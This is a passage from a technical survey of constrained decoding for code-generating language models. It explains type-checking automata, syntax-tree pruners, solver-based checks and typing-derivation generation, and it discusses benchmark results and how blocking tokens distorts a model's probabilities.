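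| DiffuCoder-7B | 79.9% | 97.0% | 37.2% | 38.1% |

Dream-7B improved most. With ten attempts per problem, the share it solved rose from 28.1% to 41.4%. DiffuCoder-7B hardly improved, although its syntax became nearly perfect. Every remaining syntax error came from an output that reached the 256-token limit, typically because the model kept repeating itself.

Forcing the models to write from left to right, so that an ordinary checker would work, often gave worse results than using no constraints. With ten attempts per problem, it reduced LLaDA-8B's share of solved C++ problems from 24.9% to 16.2%.

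The extra running time, which Zhang and colleagues call negligible, was 2–7% for JSON, Java and Go, but averaging their C++ times over the four models gives an increase of about 28%.

LAVE helps most when a diffusion model fills in several tokens per step. Filling in several at once is the main reason to use a diffusion model, but it also causes many of the model's syntax errors. In the C++ tests, the models filled in about two tokens per step. When Dream-7B filled in only one, it solved 37.8% of the problems without constraints and 39.0% with LAVE. Both scores were higher than its score with LAVE at the faster setting. Qwen2.5-7B, a left-to-right model of similar size, solved 60.4% both with and without constraints.

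## How can a language model that writes text be held to a type system?

Type errors caused most of the compilation failures in tests by Mündler and colleagues, and a syntax checker can't catch them. To prevent them during generation, a checker has to track what the program has declared so far.

### Why a grammar is not enough

Suppose the toy language gains `let`, which names a value for use in the rest of the program. Here are two unfinished programs:

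```
let n = sum x in take
let n = sort x in take
```

`take` needs an integer, so `n` can come next if it was declared as `sum x`, which is an integer, but not if it was declared as `sort x`, which is a list. Both programs end in the same words, so whether `n` is allowed depends on a declaration that could be hundreds of lines back.

A parser with a stack can't, in general, check each use of a name against its declaration. It could put each declaration on the stack, but to read an old one it would have to discard everything above it. A program may use its names in any order and any number of times, so the discarded declarations may still be needed. Li and colleagues likewise rule out stack machines for checks that depend on context. A grammar written in advance can't have a rule for every name, because programmers can invent unlimited new ones.

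But a program has declared only finitely many names at any point, so a checker can create the rules it needs as the program grows.

### An automaton that tracks declarations

Mündler and colleagues do this with an automaton, a machine that moves between states as it reads characters. An ordinary parser's states record a position in the syntax. Theirs also carry information from earlier in the program:

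- the names in scope and their types (the Γ of the typing rules)
- the type that the current expression must have, if there is one
- the expression just written and its type, since the next operator will apply to it
- inside a function, the declared return type and whether every path so far returns a value

The part of the automaton that reads names accepts only the names currently in Γ, and each declaration adds one. An unfinished name can match several declared names, so the automaton can be in several states at once. For example, if `x` is a number and `xy` is a string, the text `x` could be the number or the start of `xy`, and reading `y` next leaves only the string. If a character leaves the automaton with no states, the software rejects the token containing that character. Because the automaton reads single characters, it works with any model's vocabulary.

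The automaton works as a checker only if every state it can reach has some path to a finished program. Mündler and colleagues call this the prefix property. With it, a text is in the prefix language exactly when the automaton is still in at least one state after reading it.

The property is easy to maintain for names and punctuation but hard for expressions, because an expression with the wrong type may still reach the required type as the model writes more. Deciding whether it can is a form of the type inhabitation problem.

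### Searching for a route between types

To answer that, the checker searches a graph whose nodes are types. Its edges are the ways to extend an expression on the right, which are accessing a member (a value or function attached to another value), calling a function and applying an operator. Here is the unfinished TypeScript from the first section again:

```
const num = Number(text);
return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
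```

1. The declaration on the first line adds `num` to Γ as a number.
2. The function `parseInt` takes a string, so the expression after the parenthesis must become a string.
3. After `num`, the expression is a number. The search starts at `number` with the goal `string`.
4. Adding another number leads back to `number`, which the search has already visited. Accessing the member `toString` leads to `() => string`, the type of a function that takes no arguments and returns a string.
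5. Calling that function leads to `string`, and the search succeeds.

The model may therefore write `.toString()` but not `, 10)`, and with the constraints CodeLlama 34B chose `.toString()`.

A successful search guarantees that a valid continuation exists, because each step corresponds to a piece of program text and constants such as `0` can supply any arguments a step needs. The search also has to follow TypeScript's rules for grouping operators. In `1 + 2.toString()`, the call applies only to the 2, so the search can't treat it as converting the whole sum to a string.

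The search can fail even when a valid continuation exists, because it has to be cut off to keep it from running forever. Some methods, such as `valueOf`, return the value they belong to. Starting from `number`, the search could follow them to `() => number`, then to `() => (() => number)`, and so on without end. It therefore skips any type that is more complex than both the current type and the goal, unless that type leads to a basic type it has not yet seen. In this example it explores `() => string`, because `string` is new, but not `() => number`. The checker is sound but incomplete, since it can reject valid programs that pass through unusually complicated types. People and models rarely write such programs.

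Mündler and colleagues proved soundness for a small core language. Their TypeScript version adds arrays, loops and many other features, for which they relied on about 400 unit tests and frequent comparisons with the official compiler.

### What happened to the generated code

The experiments tested six open models of 2 to 34 billion parameters on TypeScript versions of 159 HumanEval problems and 384 MBPP problems. The models had to write a function from a description (synthesis), convert a Python function to TypeScript (translation), or fix a program that did not compile, given the compiler's error message (repair).

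The software checked only the tokens it drew, as in Lipkin and colleagues' method. With the smallest model, the first token drawn passed the check 99.4% of the time. Checking the whole vocabulary at every step was so slow that every task exceeded the five-minute limit.

The table shows the synthesis results on HumanEval, with four programs per problem and therefore 636 per model.

| Model | Compile errors, unconstrained | Compile errors, constrained | pass@1, unconstrained | pass@1, constrained |
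|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 103 | 44 | 29.1% | 30.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 45 | 13 | 56.6% | 58.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 15 | 2 | 69.5% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 26 | 5 | 68.9% | 71.1% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 86 | 28 | 41.0% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17 | 2 | 79.6% | 81.8% |

Type constraints reduced compile errors in synthesis by an average of 75% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP across the six models. Removing every syntax error would have reduced compile errors by only 9% and 5%, respectively.

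The effect on correctness was much smaller. Pass@1 rose by a relative 3.5% in synthesis, or just under two percentage points, and by a relative 5% in translation. Most wrong programs compile, so a type checker cannot catch them. For example, 71% of Gemma 2 2B's HumanEval programs failed the tests, but only 16% failed to compile.

On the repair task, the relative gain was 37%, or about 7.6 percentage points. The weaker models usually failed to fix the broken programs without help. Gemma 2 2B's pass@1 on HumanEval repairs rose from 11.6% to 20.9%, while Qwen2.5's rose from 65.4% to 71.2%.

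The checker covers only part of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues first let the model write without constraints, kept every program that compiled, and used constrained decoding only to replace the ones that failed. A program that doesn't compile can't pass any tests, so replacing it could not lower pass@1. The experiment had no condition in which the model tried again without constraints, so some of the gain in pass@1 could come from the second attempt. When Biagiola and colleagues applied the same checker to every program, functional correctness fell in nearly all settings.

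The results are still good evidence that the constraints can rescue a failed program. Of the 26 programs by Gemma 2 27B that compiled only after the constrained attempt, 17 also passed their tests. For Qwen2.5, 15 of 21 did.

Some of the fixes came from rules that have little to do with the types of individual expressions. DeepSeek Coder wrote a function to find a number's largest divisor, with a loop that returned the answer as soon as it found one. If the loop found no divisor, the function would end without returning a value, which TypeScript does not allow here. The checker blocked the closing brace until every path returned a value, so the model added `return 1`.

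Mündler and colleagues report that type checking increased the median generation time per problem by an average of 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP, although the six HumanEval increases they list average 34%. Their checker is written in unoptimised Python, so an optimised one would probably add less time.

### Missing features and programs that never end

The TypeScript checker has 11,249 lines of code, while the official compiler has more than 427,000. Besides calls to functions defined later in the program, the checker does not support:

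- classes and types that the program defines itself
- most library imports
- enums (types that consist of a fixed list of named values)
- `for...in` loops
- assignments that unpack several values at once
- functions whose return type TypeScript has to infer

Most of these matter little for short exercises, but they rule out most real projects, which have many files that import from one another.

The checker is deliberately stricter than TypeScript in a few places. One example is its handling of `reduce`, which combines the elements of a list into a single result. If the starting value is an empty list with no stated type, TypeScript infers a list that can never hold anything, so adding a number to it is an error. This confuses experienced programmers too. The checker requires a type annotation there, which fixed a program by Gemma 2 9B.

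Even with a sound checker, a model may never finish its program. CodeLlama 34B, asked to write a function that sorts part of a list, started to write `.sort` after an element of the list. The element was a number, and numbers have no such member, so the checker blocked it and the model wrote `.toString` instead. It then kept adding calls to the expression (`slice`, `concat`, `split`, `reverse`, `join`, then the same again) until it ran out of tokens. Every step was well-typed and left some way to complete the program, but the checker doesn't make the model take it. Most of the compile errors that remained under constraints were unfinished programs like this one, which had reached the limit of 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds.

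### Pruning a set of syntax trees

The automaton mixes typing rules with details of the written language, such as spacing and operator order, so supporting another language or rule means reworking much of it. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. Its tool takes a grammar and one or more pruners, which are functions that remove unwanted programs from a set of syntax trees. Only these inputs have to change for a new language or rule.

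Their introductory example is to write a sum of odd numbers whose total is even. Suppose the text so far is `1+2`.

1. The software lists the ways to read the text. The `2` could be a complete number or the beginning of a longer one.
2. It builds the set of all syntax trees that the text could lead to. This contains 1 plus 2, 1 plus any longer number that starts with 2, and all of these with further additions.
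3. One pruner removes every tree that contains an even number. This eliminates the trees in which 2 is complete, but `1+21` remains.
4. Another pruner removes every tree with an odd total. The total of `1+21` is 22, so it stays.
5. The set is not empty, so the text can still become a valid answer.

If the model now proposes `+`, the 2 is final and the pruners empty the set, so the software rejects the token. If it proposes another `2`, the text can still become `1+221`, so the software accepts it.

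The set in step 2 is infinite, but it has a finite description that refers to itself, just as the toy grammar's line for L describes infinitely many list programs by defining L partly in terms of L. The pruners transform the set's description without listing the trees. A fixed-point pass, like the one that removed `bool` from the toy language, then determines whether any trees are left.

A type pruner takes the names in scope and a required type, and removes the trees that don't fit. In the toy example `take (s`, it removes the trees that begin with `take (sort` and keeps those that begin with `take (sum`.

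Function calls are harder in a language where programs can build and return functions. If neither the function nor its argument is complete, infinitely many pairs of types could fit together, so the pruner waits to constrain the argument until the function is complete. Since models write from left to right, the function's type is always available before the argument starts. The pruner also cuts off function types nested more than three levels deep, because otherwise the finite description could grow without limit.

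With these shortcuts, the pruner keeps every well-typed program in the part of TypeScript it covers, but it could let through an ill-typed one with very deeply nested types. Nagy and colleagues found no such types in the programs their models wrote. Mündler and colleagues' search makes the opposite error, since it can reject a well-typed program.

The table shows the share of each method's runs that produced a program that compiled. The runs covered 72 MBPP tasks, three models and five temperature settings.

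| | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B | CodeLlama 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 59% | 86% | 72% |
| ChopChop, grammar only | 35% | 80% | 66% |
| ChopChop, types | 76% | 94% | 89% |
| Mündler and colleagues' checker | 94% | 98% | 96% |

The grammar alone did worse than no constraints. It covers a small fragment of TypeScript without arrays or strings, so it blocked programs that would have compiled. The models often used those features despite instructions in the prompt to avoid them, especially at high temperatures. The specialised checker probably did best because it supports much more of the language. The comparison measures only whether programs compile, not whether they solve the task.

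On Nagy and colleagues' hardware, CodeLlama 13B took 81 milliseconds per token without constraints, and type checking added 107 to 173 milliseconds. That is a substantial slowdown, though they consider it a very minor drawback.

The benefit of writing pruners is clearer for rules that no type system expresses. In another experiment, the models had to rewrite a formula as an equivalent program, for example by naming its parts. The software used the original formula and a list of rules, such as `a + b = b + a`, to compute a compact representation of all the programs that the rules could produce. The pruner kept only the trees in that set. Without constraints, the models succeeded in only 26 of 150 runs, even when the prompt told them how to mark off their code. They succeeded in 39 runs with the grammar and 124 with the pruner.

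The grammar helped so little partly because it allowed any name to follow any other as a function call. CodeLlama 7B could write an English sentence that began "Here is an equivalent refactored version", and it parsed as a program. The equivalence pruner blocks such sentences because their words are not variables in the original formula.

The models tested in ChopChop also got stuck. With only the grammar enforced, CodeLlama 7B wrote a TypeScript program that declared a variable as constant and later assigned it a new value. A type pruner would accept the declaration, which is legal, and block the assignment, but by then the model is following an approach that can't work. Nagy and colleagues observed that models in this position tend to fill the remaining space with blank lines, comments or ever deeper arithmetic.

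### Handing the question to a logic solver

Many dangerous programs are well-typed. Here is an unfinished C function, similar to an example from Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *AGDECODE*:

```
void store(int n) {
    int *p = malloc(sizeof(int));
    *p = 16 / n;
```

The function `malloc` requests memory and returns a null pointer if it can't get any. The last line writes to that memory without checking the pointer and divides by `n`, which could be 0. A C compiler accepts both. The assignment would be safe if the line `if (p == NULL || n == 0) return;` came before it. To catch such errors, a checker has to track which conditions hold on each path through the program.

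AGDecode starts from an attribute grammar, in which each rule comes with equations about the parts of the tree. In the toy language, the rule for `take` would make the result a list if the first argument is an integer and the second is a list, and an error otherwise. Other equations pass information down the tree, such as the names in scope. In an unfinished program, each hole adds unknowns to the equations. For C, the equations also cover values. The equation for division sets the result to the left side divided by the right side and requires that the right side not be 0.

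The software translates all this into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, a general-purpose solver, which checks whether the holes can be filled so that no execution can reach an error. Someone who wants to enforce a new rule only has to write the equations. Maghera and colleagues argue that ChopChop is a poor fit for such rules because its descriptions would need a separate symbol for every value a variable could have. They did not run ChopChop on their C tasks.

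AGDecode is provably sound and complete if the solver always gives an answer, and the core of the proof was checked in the proof assistant Rocq. Real solvers sometimes run out of time, which the tool handles in one of two modes. Conservative mode rejects the token, which never lets an unsafe program through but can block a safe one. Speculative mode accepts the token and continues. Each later check covers the whole program so far, so a later success also confirms the tokens that the solver could not decide earlier.

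Maghera and colleagues tested speculative mode on 77 HumanEval problems that involve pointers or memory, which they had converted from C++ to C. CodeLlama 13B wrote the programs at three temperatures, and each check was limited to five seconds. They prompted the model to check all pointer arguments before using them.

| Temperature | Checks | Rejected | Accepted as valid | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
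| 0.3 | 3,911 | 46.1% | 30.6% | 23.3% |
| 0.5 | 3,602 | 43.9% | 30.8% | 25.4% |
| 0.7 | 4,291 | 38.9% | 39.4% | 21.7% |

Rejecting a token took a median of one or two milliseconds. Confirming that a token was valid took a median of 1.1 to 2 seconds, far longer than the model needs to write it. Most time-outs came in the middle of an expression. After `arr[i`, for instance, the index could be `i`, `i + 1`, or any other expression that starts with the letter i. Once the statement is complete, only one possibility remains and the check is quick. Maghera and colleagues conclude that checking every token is mostly infeasible and that checking at the end of each statement may work better.

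The rules affected what the model could write. In one program, the line `assert(arr);`, which stops the program if the pointer `arr` is null, came before a loop that read from the array. When the researchers removed that line, the checker blocked the bracket in `arr[`. A model can recover from this by writing a null check such as `arr == NULL` instead. It rarely recovers after writing `*`, C's symbol for following a pointer, because it then needs a pointer known to be safe and may not have one.

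AGDecode can't yet go back and change earlier tokens, so it can't repair a mistake that a later check reveals. If a check fails after several tokens that the solver could not decide, any of them could be the cause. AGDecode also has no model of memory, so it can't guarantee memory safety in general. Maghera and colleagues do not report how many of the 77 programs were finished, safe or correct, so their experiment measures the overhead of the checks but not whether they improve the programs.

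## Can a model write the program and its typing proof together?

A checker that blocks ill-typed tokens doesn't change the model, which still writes plain text and learned about types only from plain text. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *TyFLow* that this limits how much blocking can help. Their example is a Java function that should return the first odd number in a list of `Integer` objects. The function must return a plain `int`, but returning an element of the list is legal because Java converts `Integer` to `int` automatically. CodeT5 returned a variable, `num`, that didn't exist. With type constraints, it wrote a well-typed program that was still wrong. The researchers suggest that CodeT5 gave the right expression a low probability because it treated the conversion as a type error. Blocking can't fix that, because it removes ill-typed options without making the right one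 more likely than the other well-typed ones.

In the TyFlow system, the model outputs the steps of a proof that a program is well-typed, and the software extracts the program from the proof.

### A proof that contains its program

TyFlow starts without a program and constructs a proof that a well-typed program exists. In constructive logic, a proof that something exists must produce an example, so any such proof contains a well-typed program. The proof is the typing derivation, and the program is one part of it, whereas in the Curry–Howard reading the program itself is the proof of a theorem.

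The derivation determines the program because each typing rule covers one construct. The derivation of `take 1 (sort x)` uses the rules for `take`, `1`, `sort` and `x`, which are enough to rebuild the program. In the toy language, a tree generator would draw the same sequence from the typed grammar, so the method adds nothing. Huang and colleagues describe grammar-rule representations as a special case of their own representation. The two differ in languages with variables and functions, where a choice in one part of the program can fix a type in another.

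### Four steps to a small program

The example program is `(λx:bool. x) true`. The part in parentheses is a function that takes a true-or-false value called x and returns it unchanged, and the program applies this function to `true`. It needs four typing rules:

```
 x : t is in Γ
---------------  (Var)      ----------------  (True)
   Γ ⊢ x : t                 Γ ⊢ true : bool

    Γ, x : t1 ⊢ p : t2
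---------------------------  (Fun)
 Γ ⊢ (λx:t1. p) : t1 → t2

 Γ ⊢ p1 : t1 → t2     Γ ⊢ p2 : t1
----------------------------------  (App)
          Γ ⊢ p1 p2 : t2
```

At each step, the software shows the model a goal with unknowns, and the model picks a rule. The software gives the rule's variables fresh names and unifies the rule's conclusion with the goal. If that fails, the software rejects the rule; otherwise, the rule's conditions become the new goals. An empty space before ⊢ means that no variables are in scope yet.

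| Step | Goal | Rule | What becomes known | Program so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `⊢ p : t` | App | p = p1 p2, t = t2 | `p1 p2` |
| 2 | `⊢ p1 : t1 → t2` | Fun | p1 = λx1:t3. p3, t1 = t3, t2 = t4 | `(λx1:t3. p3) p2` |
| 3 | `x1 : t3 ⊢ p3 : t4` | Var | x1 = x, p3 = x, t3 = t4 = bool | `(λx:bool. x) p2` |
| 4 | `⊢ p2 : bool` | True | p2 = true | `(λx:bool. x) true` |

**Step 1.** Nothing about the program is known yet, so any of these rules except Var would fit. The model picks App, which opens two goals, a function p1 from t1 to t2 and an argument p2 of type t1. Osera had difficulty with this rule because reading it upwards leaves t1 unknown. TyFlow keeps t1 as an unknown and continues.

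**Step 2.** The software works on the function first. The goal's type is `t1 → t2`, which can't equal `bool`, so the rule for `true` would fail. The model picks Fun, which leaves one new goal, the body p3, and adds the function's parameter to the context.

In step 3, the model picks the Var rule. This rule requires the variable to be in the context, which the software can test directly once it has actual names and types. The software prompts the model for them, and the model outputs `x` for both names and `bool` for both types. The software then confirms that `x : bool` is in the context. If the model had written `y` for the variable in the body, the test would have failed.

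**Step 4.** Step 2 made t1 equal to t3, and step 3 made t3 equal to `bool`, so the remaining goal has changed from `⊢ p2 : t1` to `⊢ p2 : bool`, although the model hasn't worked on it yet. The model picks True for `p2`, and no goals remain.

The model outputs only the sequence App, Fun, Var with its four values, and True. Each goal is in effect a typed hole with its context attached. In the earlier example `let n = sum x in take`, the goal after `take` would be an integer with `x : list` and `n : int` in scope, so the model would not have to look back through the program for the declaration of `n`.

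### Why the method is sound and complete

Huang and colleagues prove that every program TyFlow finishes is well-typed (soundness) and that TyFlow can reach any well-typed program through some sequence of decisions (completeness). The proof matches two trees. One is the ordinary typing derivation, whose nodes are finished statements such as `⊢ λx:bool. x : bool → bool`. The other records how TyFlow built the program, and its nodes are goals paired with the values found for their unknowns, such as `⊢ p1 : t1 → t2` with p1 = λx:bool. x and t1 = t2 = bool. The trees match if they have the same shape and use the same rule at each node, and if filling in each goal's unknowns gives the statement at the same node of the typing derivation.

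The method is sound because a completed construction tree becomes a typing derivation when every unknown is replaced with its final value. Each node is then a correct use of a typing rule, since unification made its goal equal to the rule's conclusion, the goals below it are the rule's conditions, and the software has run every direct test.

To prove completeness, we retrace the typing derivation of any well-typed program from the root. At each node, we pick the rule that the derivation uses, and whenever the software needs a value, we supply the one in the derivation. It remains to show that unification never fails. This holds because the software always uses the most general unifier, which adds no constraints beyond those needed to make the two sides equal. In step 2, the software could have made the types equal by also setting t3 to `bool`. That would have been harmless here, but it would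 have excluded every program in which the parameter has another type. With the most general unifier, the derivation's statement remains one of the ways to fill in the goal. Once the first goal is complete, its values are those of the derivation, so the same argument applies to the next goal.

Completeness guarantees that every well-typed program can be generated, but a generator can still reach a dead end, as when the toy generator gave `sum` to `map` and was left needing a list of lists. Mündler and colleagues' checker searches ahead for a way to reach the required type, whereas TyFlow checks only whether the chosen rule fits. TyFlow uses beam search, which keeps several of the most likely sequences at once, and it drops a sequence when a rule fails instead of backtracking.

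### Training data from a type checker

Very little existing code comes with typing derivations, but a type checker can produce them. The software parses a program, has the checker build its derivation, and retraces that derivation as in the completeness proof, recording each goal and the correct decision for it. Any well-typed program in the supported part of the language can become training data this way.

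The language's implementer has to provide a grammar, the typing rules and a checker that returns whole derivations. Each rule must have the form "if these statements hold and this computable test passes, then this conclusion holds", which logicians call a constrained Horn clause. Rules of this form can express any computable property, so the method could in theory enforce much more than types, though Huang and colleagues tried it only with types.

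TyFlow uses encoder-decoder models, in which an encoder network reads the input and a decoder network writes the output. An ordinary encoder reads its input once, but TyFlow's reads the task description and the current goal again after every decision, because each decision changes the goal. The decoder therefore always has the types and variables in scope at that point.

### Results on SuFu and Java

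One of the two languages in the experiments was SuFu, a small functional language for automatic program optimisation, with an unusual type system that marks the data structures to be optimised. Its public repository has 290 programs with tests, many of them textbook algorithms, such as finding the largest sum among all the tails of a list. The researchers added English descriptions, which a language model drafted and experts corrected. They trained on 80% of the tasks and tested on the remaining 58.

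The Java tasks came from the Java version of MBPP, restricted to a subset of the language that excludes features such as lambda expressions and multithreading. The researchers say they tested on 10% of 608 tasks, or about 61, but most of their percentages fit a test set of 67.

The text models were CodeT5, with 220 million parameters, and T5Gemma 2, with 2 billion. TyFlow had a version built on each. The numbers of solved tasks below were calculated from the published percentages.

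| Language | Model | Programs that fail to compile | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuFu (58 tasks) | CodeT5 220M | 83.1% | 14 | 19 |
| | TyFlow 220M | 0% | 22 | 27 |
| | T5Gemma 2 2B | 61.2% | 17 | 22 |
| | TyFlow 2B | 0% | 25 | 29 |
| Java (about 67 tasks) | CodeT5 220M | 38.5% | 7 | 14 |
| | TyFlow 220M | 3.5% | 8 | 19 |
| | T5Gemma 2 2B | 15.2% | 12 | 24 |
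| | TyFlow 2B | 3.1% | 15 or 16 | 27 |

TyFlow 220M raised pass@1 on SuFu from 24.1% to 37.9%, a much larger gain than Mündler and colleagues found for TypeScript. CodeT5 had only 232 SuFu programs to learn from and got the types wrong most of the time, so there was much more room for improvement. TyFlow 220M also beat the text model with nine times as many parameters. On Java, which CodeT5 had seen in pretraining, the larger text model beat TyFlow 220M. TyFlow 220M nearly eliminated compile errors on Java but increased the number of tasks solved on the first attempt by only one.

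All SuFu compile errors are type errors, so TyFlow removes them all. The remaining Java errors come from checks outside the type system the researchers implemented, such as the compiler's rule against unreachable code.

These test sets are very small. If the two SuFu results were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 22 to 14 about one time in ten. Both models attempted the same tasks, so the gap would be stronger evidence of a real difference if TyFlow solved nearly every task that CodeT5 solved. The ten-attempt figure is also uncertain, because TyFlow 220M solved 31 tasks instead of 27 in another version of the same evaluation.

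Two choices in the training may have favoured TyFlow or inflated the scores. The researchers first trained it on a separate dataset of coding tasks to get it used to the new format, and they describe no such training for the text models. They also saved several versions of the model during training and evaluated the best one. The data was split only into training and test sets, so they may have used the test tasks to choose that version.

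### How much comes from the proof format?

The researchers switched on TyFlow's components one at a time and compared TyFlow with simpler ways of using types. All rows below are for SuFu and the 220M model.

| Version | Programs that fail to compile | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 83% | 14 | 19 |
| Plain text, discarding programs that don't compile | – | 18 | 19 |
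| Typing proof first, then program | 64% | 18 | 21 |
| Program first, then typing proof | 57% | 17 | 23 |
| TyFlow's decisions, no checks | 74% | 14 | 21 |
| + software blocks ungrammatical decisions | 72% | 16 | 21 |
| + software blocks ill-typed decisions | 0% | 22 | 25 |
| + model re-reads the current goal | 0% | 22 | 27 |

Huang and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusion that the format teaches the model the type system. Without checks, a model trained to write typing decisions solved as many tasks on the first attempt as one trained on plain text, and 74% of its programs still failed to compile. Most of the improvement came when the software began to block ill-typed decisions. Re-reading the goal added two solved tasks when the model had ten attempts and none when it had one.

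The format may still help once type checking is added. TyFlow with type checks solved 22 tasks on the first attempt, compared with 18 for plain text with the broken programs discarded, and the gap was wider with ten attempts. But TyFlow also had the extra training, and it checks types during generation, so ill-typed partial programs don't take up places in the beam. No experiment tested a plain-text CodeT5 with ill-typed tokens blocked during generation. The researchers treat discarding as equivalent to this, although they note that blocking tokens can distort a model's probabilities.

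The two versions that wrote the proof separately had no software checks, so the fair comparison is with TyFlow run without checks. They matched it or did slightly better. Their output was much longer, averaging 752 tokens against TyFlow's 410, because they wrote the program and the proof one after the other. On Java, the proof-first version solved 8 tasks on the first attempt and 18 within ten, nearly the same as TyFlow's 8 and 19, even though 38% of its programs failed to compile.

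If a model writes the proof separately, nothing forces it to match the program. Models are also worse at writing formal proofs than at making correct judgements. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), five models judged pairs of programs and were right on 906 of 1,000 tasks when they could answer freely. On 377 tasks, a model gave the right answer but didn't produce a proof that the checker accepted. Proofs about program behaviour like these are usually much harder than typing derivations.

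*Why Code, Why Now* (2026) argues, contrary to TyFlow, that "code generation succeeds precisely because generation does not require proof". On this view, the model only has to guess well, and an independent checker confirms the guess without having to find it. TyFlow's results without checking fit this view. But the number of solved tasks jumped once the software blocked ill-typed decisions during writing, which suggests that the timing of the check also matters.

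### Larger models and later work

Nobody appears to have trained a model close to the size of the leading ones on typing decisions. Besides cost, one obstacle is that most current language models have no separate encoder, so a designer would have to insert each new goal into the text, making it much longer. In a real project, the goal's context would also include the contents of every imported library. The supported part of the language would have to grow too, along with its typing rules. The Java subset covers about 78% of the programs in a benchmark of short exercises, and would cover much less of ordinary Java code.

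The closest later experiment with strong models, *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), concerns a harder kind of proof. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had to write programs in Lean together with machine-checked proofs that the programs meet a formal specification. P³ has the model plan the program and the proof together before writing either, whereas the usual method is to write the program first and then try to prove it correct. One example is a function that returns the largest number in a list. A version that calls itself on the rest of the list has a simple proof that follows the same steps. A shorter version that goes through the list keeping a running maximum is harder to verify, because the proof needs an extra lemma that covers every possible starting value. With a joint plan, the model can take that lemma into account before choosing which version to write.

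P³ solved more tasks than either of two simpler methods on all three benchmarks and with all four models, beating the better one by 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points. To isolate the effect of planning the proof, the researchers also used Claude Opus 4.7 to compare planning only the code with planning both the code and the proof. On Verina, a set of 189 textbook-style tasks, planning only the code solved 132 and planning both solved 141. On 108 tasks taken from real software libraries, planning only the code solved 15 and planning both solved 24. The researchers ran each configuration once, so some of the difference could be luck.

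The P³ result shows that thinking about the proof early can change which program a strong model writes, and that the change helps. This applies only partly to TyFlow, because a type checker can rebuild the typing derivation of almost any well-typed program without help. A model therefore rarely has to choose a different algorithm to make its types provable.

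## Does forcing validity make programs more likely to be right?

In the experiments so far, enforcing syntax or types removed many invalid programs but added far fewer correct ones. One reason is that most wrong programs were already valid. Another is that a checker changes which valid programs a model writes, which can help or hurt correctness.

### Blocking tokens and discarding programs

Suppose a model writing in the toy language starts 90% of its programs with `take` and 10% with `sort`. It learned `take` from a library that puts the list first, so it nearly always writes `take x 1` instead of `take 1 x`. Only 1% of its `take` programs are well-typed, while all of its `sort` programs are.

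One way to get a valid program is to draw whole programs and discard the invalid ones. Of 1,000 programs drawn, 900 begin with `take`, and 9 of those are valid. The other 100 begin with `sort`, and all of them are valid. So `take` begins 9 of the 109 remaining programs, or about 8%.

Blocking works one token at a time. The checker allows `take`, because `take` can still lead to a valid program, so the model writes it 90% of the time. The checker blocks the list only at the next token. The model can't go back, so it has to write a number, which it had given a probability of 1%.

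| | Begins with `take` | Begins with `sort` |
|---|---|---|
| All drafts | 90% | 10% |
| Valid drafts, as a share of all drafts | 0.9% | 10% |
| After discarding invalid programs | 8% | 92% |
| With blocking | 90% | 10% |

The general rule follows from the formula for a single token. Let P be the model's original probability for a valid program, V the probability that a whole draft is valid, and Z₁, Z₂, ... the total probability of the legal tokens at each step. The new probability of the program is

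```
discarding:  P / V
blocking:    P / (Z₁ × Z₂ × ... × Zₙ)
```

Discarding keeps the ratios between valid programs because V is the same for all of them. The Z values differ from program to program, so blocking can change those ratios. In this example, Z₂ is 0.01 after `take` and 1 after `sort`, so blocking makes every valid `take` program 100 times more likely and leaves the probabilities of the `sort` programs unchanged.

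Huang and colleagues are therefore wrong to call discarding "functionally equivalent to constrained decoding" in their evaluation of TyFlow.

Which method is better depends on the task. If the right program is `sort x`, discarding makes it about nine times more likely and blocking doesn't change its probability. If the right program is `take 1 x` and the model only got the order of the arguments wrong, blocking helps far more.

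Neither method can make a correct program less likely if the checker is complete, because both formulas divide P by a number that is at most 1. An incomplete checker gives some correct programs a probability of zero. A fall in correctness under constraints is therefore a sign that the checker rejects valid programs or is so slow that the model runs out of time.

### Going back to an earlier token

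The same distortion occurs in real code. In *AdapTrack*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) asked a model to complete a function that computes the rank of a matrix with PyTorch 2.0, a machine-learning library. Older versions had `matrix_rank`, which has since moved to `linalg.matrix_rank`. The checker had information on which functions version 2.0 contains.

| Function | Exists in version 2.0 | Model alone | With blocking |
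|---|---|---|---|
| `matrix_rank` | no | 57.44% | 0% |
| `linalg.matrix_rank` | yes | 19.21% | 20.12% |
| `matrix_power` | yes | 0.20% | 57.70% |

Blocking made `matrix_power`, which multiplies a matrix by itself, the most likely answer. The model began with the token `matrix` 60.46% of the time, and the checker allowed it because `matrix_power` and `matrix_exp` exist. After `matrix_`, the model assigned 99.59% of its probability to `rank`. The checker blocked `rank`, which left `power` as the most likely remaining option.

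AdapTrack lets the software undo earlier tokens:

1. After `matrix_`, the software finds that nearly everything the model would write next is illegal.
2. It removes the illegal options from the model's original probabilities and rescales the rest. The probability of starting with `matrix` falls from 60.46% to 0.55%.
3. It keeps `matrix` with a probability of 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9%. Otherwise it goes back and draws a different first token, which usually leads to `linalg.matrix_rank`.

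The chance of drawing `matrix` and then keeping it is 60.46% × 0.9%, or the corrected 0.55%. In the toy example, the software would keep `take` about 9% of the time, and 90% × 9% gives the same 8% as discarding whole programs. The software repeats this test for every earlier token whenever it discovers new illegal options. Li and colleagues prove that the valid programs the software has explored keep the relative probabilities the model gave them. The software assumes a continuation is valid until it has checked it.

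To test this, they collected 419 functions from version 1 of TensorFlow, another machine-learning library, that need a longer name in version 2. They also took 1,000 Python files from GitHub that use such functions. The checker could determine which version the user had, but the model couldn't. The table shows how often each model's first answer was the right function under its version 2 name.

| Test | Model | No constraints | Blocking | AdapTrack |
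|---|---|---|---|---|
| 419 functions | Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 7% | 18% | 55% |
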